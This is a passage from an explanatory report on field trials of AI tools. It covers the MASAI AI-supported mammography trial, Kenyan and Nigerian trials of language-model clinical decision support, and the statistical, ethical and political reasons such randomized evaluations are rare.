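MASAI was designed mainly to test whether replacing most second readings would lead to unacceptably more interval cancers. It used a *non-inferiority* design, which suits a new method that has another advantage, such as saving labor. Researchers choose in advance the largest deterioration they would accept, called the margin, and then check whether the data rule out anything worse.

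The MASAI researchers set the margin at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group, a ratio of 1.2. At the control group's rate, that would be about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The margin is a judgment about how many extra cancers between screenings the reduced workload would justify, and patients might choose a stricter margin than a hospital short of radiologists would.

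The conclusion depends on where the whole confidence interval lies. The table compares MASAI's result with three invented ones.

| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a margin of 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Fewer interval cancers with AI |
| **0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI)** | **Not unacceptably worse; could be better, equal or slightly worse** |
| 0.75 to 1.30 | Undecided |
| 1.25 to 1.60 | Unacceptably worse |

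MASAI's estimated ratio was 0.88, and the upper end of its confidence interval was just below the margin. The trial therefore met its own criterion for success, but with a margin of 15% the result would have been inconclusive. The confidence interval corresponds to a range from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

Setting the margin in advance makes this result more useful than an ordinary finding of no significant difference. The Dane County bail trial also found no significant change in its main outcomes, but readers have to decide afterwards whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough to ignore.

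### The 12% headline

A ratio of 0.88 means 12% fewer interval cancers, and many headlines presented that reduction as established. AusDoc, for example, ran *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, also advertised a 12% reduction in *MASAI RCT* (2026).

The estimate is the best single guess, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more (p = 0.41). The researchers had listed superiority, meaning fewer interval cancers with AI, as a secondary hypothesis, and the trial did not demonstrate it. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues' acknowledgment that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction at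 these rates.

Lund University also highlighted a 27% reduction in aggressive types of interval cancer, based on 43 cases against 59. A rough 95% interval runs from 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present such breakdowns as descriptions and don't claim that they prove an effect. The estimates are all favorable, and together with the larger number of small tumors found at screening, they make a real benefit plausible. But the trial's firm conclusion is that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large increase in interval cancers.

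### What tests on stored images left open

Before MASAI, researchers had tested the same version of Transpara on stored images. It gave its top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to about 45% of the interval cancers that appeared later. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, also applied an AI system to the earlier images of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers.

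If every top score had led to a diagnosis, interval cancers would have fallen by nearly half. MASAI's confidence interval excludes a fall that large. A top score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist agrees that something needs checking and further tests find the tumor. Radiologists have good reason to dismiss many top scores, because in the trial's first 40,000 AI readings, 13 out of every 14 women with that score had no cancer found at screening.

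Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* describes a similar test with mammograms from 125,000 women, in which the company's AI detected 25% of the interval cancers that earlier readers had missed. The test measured the AI's own accuracy, so it cannot show how many of those cancers radiologists would have found with the AI's help, although a 25% reduction in interval cancers would be within MASAI's confidence interval.

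Stored images also cannot show how radiologists read when they know the AI's score, or when no colleague will check their work. These conditions may matter as much as the software. Hernström and colleagues cite studies in Sweden and Hungary in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that differences in the software and how it was used could explain the gap.

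Those two studies applied both methods to every woman's images, which is an efficient way to compare how many cancers each method finds. But a woman gets the same follow-up whichever method raised the concern, so the design cannot show which method would lead to fewer interval cancers. A fair comparison of interval cancers requires separate groups of women, with a different method used for each group.

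### Experienced readers and a changing product

All the images in MASAI came from one make of X-ray machine and were read at one Swedish center. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could work as single readers. A program with less experienced staff might lose more by removing the second reader. Radiologists could also come to rely too heavily on the AI after years of use, even if they did not during the trial.

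The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer, and the researchers are still analyzing costs. The published results also cannot show whether the program works equally well for different ethnic groups, because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity.

The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on stored images. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). The newer version therefore seems unlikely to do worse, but this comparison gives little reason to expect fewer interval cancers. The MASAI researchers plan to store the trial's images to test updated versions against the known outcomes. This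 would be an unusually good offline benchmark, though it would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

### From the trial to screening programs

Another Swedish trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, tests a different use of AI scores. Researchers invited women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but had AI scores in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who accepted to either an additional MRI scan or no additional scan. The primary outcome is advanced cancer over 27 months, which includes interval cancers, larger tumors, and tumors that have spread to the lymph nodes. Because every participant has a high score, the trial can measure how much an extra scan helps these women, which researchers couldn't learn from the scores alone.

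Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening, according to Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, in Lund University's account. The trial supports this well if a region wants to reduce the reading workload, has staff with similar experience and accepts the 20% margin. It gives much weaker support for promising women fewer interval cancers.

The UK decided to run its own trial first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million study, called EDITH, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) reports that it began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will expand to 30 sites, and that at least one radiologist will still read every image. The National Health Service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the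 current method.

If the program works, waiting means radiologists will keep doing readings they could have skipped. But a trial as large as EDITH could greatly reduce the uncertainty. If it compares two equal groups with cancer rates like Sweden's, its 95% interval would extend about 12% on either side of the estimate, compared with about 30% in MASAI. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

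## A language model checking clinicians' notes in Kenya

Clinics in Nairobi have tested a general-purpose language model across nearly all of primary care, from coughs to high blood pressure, whereas MASAI tested a program built for a single task. In a 2025 study, reviewers found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. In a randomized trial published a year later, patients of clinicians who had the tool were not detectably better off.

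Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool, AI Consult. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult works

When an officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of local treatment guidelines and examples of problems that deserve an alert. Within about three seconds, the officer sees a green tick, a yellow bell that opens optional advice, or a red pop-up. The officer must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, but can then ignore it. The model costs about 4 US cents per patient.

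An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, before the automatic alerts were introduced. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and officers evidently did not filter out most of it, since 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes.

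### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025 Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI funded and helped analyze, compared nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without the tool. It left out visits in which a patient saw officers from both groups. The main results cover seven weeks from the beginning of March, after a month in which officers got used to the tool and Penda fixed problems with it.

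To count errors, the researchers asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% |
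| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a San Francisco group that works on diagnosis, warns that such high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring them may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also often disagreed about whether there was an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two physicians reading the same notes scored only 0.22 to 0.29. This disagreement does not favor either trial group, but it makes it hard to know how serious a typical error was.

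More fundamentally, the physicians saw only what the officer had written. If an officer examined a child's ears but did not record it, a physician might count an error that never happened. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without the tool. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where ratings probably depend most on how much an officer writes down.

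Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

### A trial that counted treatment failures

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made patients' health the primary outcome. They used cluster randomization, assigning 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

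The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or, at worst, death. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with only 90. Two physicians from a Kenyan panel of six, also unaware of the patient's group, then reviewed each reported event.

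Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The main statistical result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08 (p = 0.13). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of failure rates, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The raw counts give a ratio of 1.08, or about 8% more failures.

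News reports therefore differed on the direction of the same result. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, which were 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

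### How adjustment can reverse a result

A reversal like this can happen when the two groups attend different clinics. The following figures are invented.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common.

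The split between the tool and control groups also varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If 5% of patients at Zimmerman and 1.5% at every other clinic had a treatment failure, the failure rate would be 2.3% in the tool group and 1.8% in the control group, even if the tool had no effect. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. Their adjustment also allows for differences between officers, which reduces the influence of any one officer who saw many patients and had many failures.

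Adjusting for the clinic is reasonable, since the tool could not have affected which clinic a patient visited. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to only about 12 failures per clinic. In the 2025 study, where errors were common and Penda had split the officers evenly within clinics, a similar adjustment changed the reduction in diagnostic errors only from 16.0% to 16.8%.

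The trial's estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

### What the interval leaves possible

The researchers estimate that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too imprecise to distinguish a modest benefit from none, mainly because it was designed to detect a halving of failures. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the imprecision partly to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate in the control group was 2%, as they had planned for. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

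Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe because independent reviewers attributed no serious event to it. In the tool group, 14 patients were hospitalized or died, compared with 17 in the control group. The interval for that comparison runs from 70% lower odds to 94% higher odds, so the trial did not rule out a large increase in rare harms. Unlike the MASAI researchers, they had not set in advance how much harm they would accept.

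### Better notes, similar prescribing

The Kenyan panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for completeness. All three results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

More specific measures of care showed little improvement.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
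|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics used or withheld correctly in feverish patients | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drugs prescribed without a positive test | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Adults classified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

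The first two rows cover only 315 feverish patients and 59 malaria prescriptions, so they rule out very little. The blood pressure result is more informative because it covers more than 5,500 adults. If the tool helped officers notice conditions they usually miss, one might expect more diagnoses of high blood pressure, but there is no sign of that.

Officers with the tool classified fewer people as at risk of diabetes (p = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model may have identified some of these people as already having diabetes. The published counts give little support for this, because the two groups had almost the same number of diabetes diagnoses (32 and 33), while the number classified as at risk differed by 131. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers made nine such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

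### Good advice that officers did not fully follow

The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and did not follow it in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so the panel considered at least 484 responses unjustified even though the officer had followed at least part of the advice.

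More coaching might make the tool more effective. During the first month of the 2025 study, officers with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, and 35% to 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then told each officer how they compared with colleagues and had experienced users coach them. Afterward, about 20% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and officers with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors. The trial offered no additional incentives to use the advice, so its results are closer to what a clinic could expect if it only installed the tool.

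The timing of the two studies may also have reduced the difference between the trial's groups. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control group may have just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If they kept those habits, the control group would have performed better than officers who had never used the tool. Even so, the trial found a clear difference in the notes.

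### Why better notes might not help patients

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, argues in the University of Birmingham's account that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may have only small effects on outcomes.

The formula from the first section gives an estimate of the tool's effect on treatment failures. Suppose that a treatment error doubles the chance that treatment fails. If errors occur in 57% of visits and treatment fails for 2% of all patients, the chance of failure is about 1.3% after correct treatment and 2.5% after an error. In the 2025 study, the tool removed treatment errors from about 7 visits in 100. That would prevent about one failure per 1,000 patients, far too few for this trial to detect.

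The same calculation casts doubt on the 23% estimate. To prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients by removing errors from 7 visits in 100, each removed error would have to lower the chance of failure by about 7 percentage points, but the average patient's chance is only 2%. That could happen if the tool mostly corrected errors in the care of very sick patients. Otherwise, the true benefit is probably smaller than the trial's estimate.

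The primary outcome may also miss some of the tool's effects. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days and nobody would have reported a treatment failure. One story cannot show how often alerts help find such problems, or how often they mislead officers.

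Whether patients return to a clinic depends partly on what they expected from it. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Better prescribing could therefore look like failure if it disappoints patients. Such disappointment probably had little effect on the trial's result, because officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics to similar shares of feverish patients.

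### Checking the notes against the patient

The notes may also have improved more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, using a different language-model tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient without using either plan. Later the doctor rated the original and revised plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

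After using the tool, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said it helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and only 0.9 percentage points fewer of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer necessary medicines but included slightly more useless tests.

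Other doctors, from a university and its teaching hospital, reviewed 59 of these cases using only the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans. The error rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The doctors who had examined these 59 patients found that the error rate fell by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also gave patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They did not identify significantly more of the patients who were ill.

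The doctors who read only the records may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and these doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the doctors who had met the patients may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment. The researchers had also chosen the 59 patients because the first doctors rated the original plans as especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. Nigerian health workers also have a different job and training from Kenyan clinical officers.

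Still, both Kenyan studies relied on people who read notes, and the Nigerian results are a good reason to doubt that care improved as much as the notes did. The Nigerian results also suggest that persuading clinicians to follow more of a model's advice may not be enough. Health workers there followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly more likely to follow those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. If they had followed more, they would have adopted more bad advice along with the good. Greater compliance looks more promising in Kenya, where the panel rated most red alerts highly, although that panel had not met the patients either.

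### Deciding about a tool that costs 4 cents

Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's account of the trial. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved, praised the trial to NPR for going beyond simulated cases. He thinks AI may do the most good by giving more people timely access to care. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was also not involved, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight.

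AI Consult's model costs about $40 per 1,000 patients, so even a very small benefit could justify using it. If it prevented one treatment failure per 1,000 patients, each failure avoided would cost $40. Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the model's cost of about 4 cents, but the researchers chose that comparison after the trial. These figures leave out software, coaching and staff time. Visits in the 2025 study typically took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, while the trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

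Mateen is working to bring the tool to other countries. In the World Bank version of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that language-model support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

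## Why such trials are rare

Field trials like those in Sweden and Kenya cover a tiny share of the AI tools in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of these devices and could link only 34 of them to a registered trial. Most of those studies were observational. Three had a main outcome that directly matters to patients, such as death or serious illness, while 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes.

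The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that outsiders began after a device went on sale. An earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found few randomized trials, which were reported for 6 of 691 devices.

Government tools are harder to count, because few countries have a list like the FDA's. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, searched for randomized trials published since 2023 in which an algorithm advised a human. Of the 274 they found, only 68 took place in the field, and the rest used laboratory tasks or written cases. Medicine accounted for 149 trials and abstract tasks for 62. The other 63, in the field or the laboratory, covered courts, public services, lending, hiring,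 education and everything else. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool to search for and screen the trials, so their list is probably incomplete.

Trials of generative AI in medicine are becoming more common. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 published by April 2026, whereas a review in late 2024 had found five trials of language models in health care. But half of the 73 had 100 participants or fewer, far too few to detect most effects on health.

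### How many people a trial needs

For a trial with two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the usual formula is

**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a tool lowers treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, the trial needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004², or about 17,300 people per group. If the tool lowers failures only to 1.8%, the trial needs about 73,000, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

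Assigning the tool to clinicians instead of patients raises the number further. The multiplier is

**1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × within-cluster correlation**

The correlation measures how much more alike patients of the same clinician are than patients of different clinicians. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89, and each group needs about 32,700 patients. The trial would therefore need about 730 clinicians in total, while the Kenyan trial had 103.

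A longer trial would still need many clinicians. If each clinician saw 900 patients instead of 90, each group would need about 190 clinicians, down from about 360. A chain of clinics with 100 clinicians could not reach the required precision by randomizing clinicians, however long the trial ran. It would have to find partners, or randomize patients and accept that clinicians might use what they learned from the tool on the control group.

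A trial needs far fewer people when the outcome is common. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16%, which is also a reduction of one-fifth, takes only about 1,440 people per group without clustering. Sample size is not an obstacle for an employment service with hundreds of thousands of clients, but it is a serious obstacle for studies of rare harms or small areas, as the low power of the Philadelphia patrol trial showed.

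In *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, an OECD working paper, Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) suggest ways to run trials with fewer people. They argue that a 10% significance level may be adequate when officials have to decide soon. In the first example, this would reduce each group from 17,300 people to about 13,700, but double the chance that a useless tool appears to have an effect. They also mention measuring an outcome that comes earlier in the chain from tool to result. That is riskier for AI advice, because better notes in the Kenyan trial did not show whether patients benefited.

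### Products that change before the results arrive

A criminal case can take more than a year to finish, and researchers then need time to see whether the defendant offends again. A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the bail score used in Dane County, began in Iowa in 2018. The researchers warned that credible results would take three to four years (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, 2018). A company that updates its software every year would have replaced the tested version several times by then. Chicago's police were already using version 5 of their list when the evaluation of version 1 was published.

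An old result can still be useful if the new version works in a similar way, but published trials often leave out what a buyer would need to judge whether it does. Only 23% of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed fully described which version of the model the researchers used. Raji and Liu cite a survey of 41 medical trials, 93% of which did not analyze the model's errors. If a hospital knew which errors had harmed patients in a trial, it could check whether the new version still made them.

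Some trials are also much faster. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. An agency that plans to keep updating a tool could keep a small, randomly chosen control group through each update, so that it always had a current comparison. This would measure whether the agency's practice of using and updating the tool helps, which is a slightly different question but usually the one the agency needs answered.

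### Whether it is fair to withhold the tool

Before the Dane County trial, its designers at Harvard had to reassure judges that it would not violate defendants' rights to due process and equal protection. Public defenders worried that an algorithm would replace the judge's discretion. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) recounts that the researchers answered both groups in repeated meetings, stressing that officials could ignore the score. In some countries the legal obstacle is larger. According to Jacobzone and colleagues, France amended its constitution in 2003 to allow experiments in public services, which rules on equal access could otherwise prevent.

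One objection to randomized trials is that they treat people in the same position differently, for example because one has an even case number. But defendants' treatment already depends on which judge they happen to get, since judges in Kentucky differed greatly in how often they granted release without money bail. Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of each procedure, and the control group keeps whatever it was already receiving.

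Whether withholding the tool wrongs the control group depends on what people know about the tool. Nobody has much of a claim to a bail score that might do nothing or make decisions worse. Jacobzone and colleagues consider randomization particularly justified when it is uncertain whether a program works, or when there is not enough of it for everyone, as in Chicago's lottery for jobs and therapy. Neither condition holds for a tool with strong evidence of benefit and almost no cost per user. A trial should therefore have a rule for stopping early if the results become clear.

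Consent is a harder problem because a patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but a defendant cannot choose another court and a family cannot decline a child protection investigation. Asking for consent could also bias the comparison, since people who expect a bad score might refuse. One reply is that the agency could legally use the tool in every case without asking anyone, so requiring consent only when it uses the tool in half of them would protect people from the study but not from the tool. This seems right when both procedures are lawful and the official still makes the decision. It would not justify randomly detaining people or letting untested software decide cases on its own.

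### How the Iowa trial ended

Polk County, which includes Des Moines, began using the PSA in January 2018, and Linn County followed in July. The Harvard lab that ran the Dane County trial conducted a randomized trial in both. Judges in Polk County received the score if the booking number was even. In Linn County, assignment depended on a person's permanent identification number, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. The lab planned to randomize for two years and follow people for two more.

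In May 2018, legislators passed a budget bill that would have ended the program immediately. Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018) reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Gary Worthan, said he was worried about the release of people who commit major crimes and objected that legislators could not see the software. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the provision ending the program but told state agencies to stop participating after December 31. She said further use should wait until the data could be analyzed.

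By December, Polk County had held more than 9,000 first hearings, but only 5,233 of those cases had finished. Griffin and colleagues warned that the finished cases were probably not typical, because cases that end quickly tend to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records. They found no credible evidence that the score had raised or lowered jail time, missed court dates or new crime, and recommended letting the trial finish.

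The Iowa General Assembly's *Senate File 615* (2019), a budget act that Reynolds signed in May, instead banned the PSA from pretrial hearings until legislators specifically authorized it. The lack of results then counted against the program. Drew Klein, state director of a conservative group that wanted the program to continue, said he had talked with the governor's staff about finding data to justify an extension. "Unfortunately, the Harvard study failed to provide that data," he said in Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* (2019).

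Bleeding Heartland, a political blog critical of the governor, attributes the ban to the bail bond industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail. The state's largest bail bond company hired lobbyists before the 2018 session. One of its owners gave $10,100 to the governor's campaign and $28,050 to Republican legislators in that election cycle. Worthan acknowledged talking to people in the industry. None of this proves that the company's money changed any votes.

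The loss to research was considerable. At the 2018 pace, Polk County alone would have supplied roughly three times as many hearings as the Dane County trial. If Iowa's judges shared the work, the two counties would also have had more than one main decision-maker. The trial was easy to stop because the judges relied on the state's corrections department for the scores, whereas in Dane County a county office produced them. Researchers could make such trials harder to cancel by getting a written commitment to the full period from everyone who supplies scores or data, although a legislature can still override it. Iowa's ban may not be permanent, since *House File 2222*, a bill introduced in the Iowa General Assembly in 2026, would let courts require a risk assessment for some defendants.

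### Who gains from a null result

A company that can already sell its product takes a risk by testing it. A good result may bring more customers, but a null result gives existing ones a reason to leave. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in medical AI companies care more about FDA clearance than about proof of benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials they found.

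Published results are much more favorable than the trials described so far would suggest. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive primary result. Many medical tools may work well, but it could also be that the trials measured outcomes that are easy to improve, or that null results went unpublished.

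Agencies have similar reasons to avoid a trial. An official who has bought a tool and defended it in public gains little from learning that it does nothing. Jacobzone and colleagues note that evaluators inside an agency may be biased toward preserving its programs, and that politicians often do not ask for evaluations.

But the public gains from a null result, because the agency can stop paying for the tool. Kent's police spent £100,000 a year for five years on crime forecasts but could not show that the forecasts reduced crime. That total of £500,000 is more than the largest grants, of $300,000, in a US competition for low-cost randomized trials that Jacobzone and colleagues describe. A buyer can change the vendor's incentives by making a trial a condition of the contract, or by paying the full price only if outcomes improve.

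### What agencies and regulators accept instead

Most agencies rely on accuracy tests, written assessments of possible harm, or pilots. An accuracy test can uncover a bad model, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model, but it does not measure what users do with the predictions. Canada requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes the assessment as covering potential effects on rights, fairness and accountability. It can lead an agency to add safeguards or drop a bad idea, but the agency is still predicting effects rather than measuring them.

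A pilot uses the tool on real cases. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review decisions after they are made, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

This is a reasonable way to catch frequent mistakes before many people are exposed to them, but it is less informative about rare ones. If physicians found no serious error among the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. The pilot also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients do better or worse than they would with a doctor, or whether the service reaches people who would otherwise have gone untreated.

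The state could learn more from the same number of people by randomly offering the AI to 250 patients and an ordinary appointment to 250 others. If half of those with appointments had clearer skin three months later, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 percentage points. It would probably miss smaller differences, but the state might accept those in exchange for cheaper and faster care.

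Regulators seldom ask for randomized trials. Of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list through 2025, 1,376 reached the market through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. This route requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which it can usually do without a new trial. A trial of effects on patients' health would make little sense for software that only measures a bone on an X-ray, but the case for one is much stronger when a device influences who gets treatment.

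The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not require a comparison group or apply to the state courts, county agencies and local police forces that ran most of the American tools described so far.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter conditions for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, courts, public benefits and hiring. Makers must manage risks, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and make the system appropriately accurate. Before public bodies first use such a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require a comparison group. It allows makers to test these systems in real conditions before selling them, but generally only with the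 informed consent of the people involved, which could make a trial in a court or welfare office difficult.

### Cheaper ways to run a trial

An agency that wants every office to have a tool eventually can still randomize the order in which offices receive it. Suppose 12 offices adopt a tool over six months, two at a time in random order. After three months, six offices have the tool and six do not. Nobody is permanently excluded, and the agency can train staff gradually. But because more offices have the tool in later months, researchers have to separate its effect from any trend over time. Once every office has the tool, no control group remains for measuring long-term effects. Only 2 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi found used such a design.

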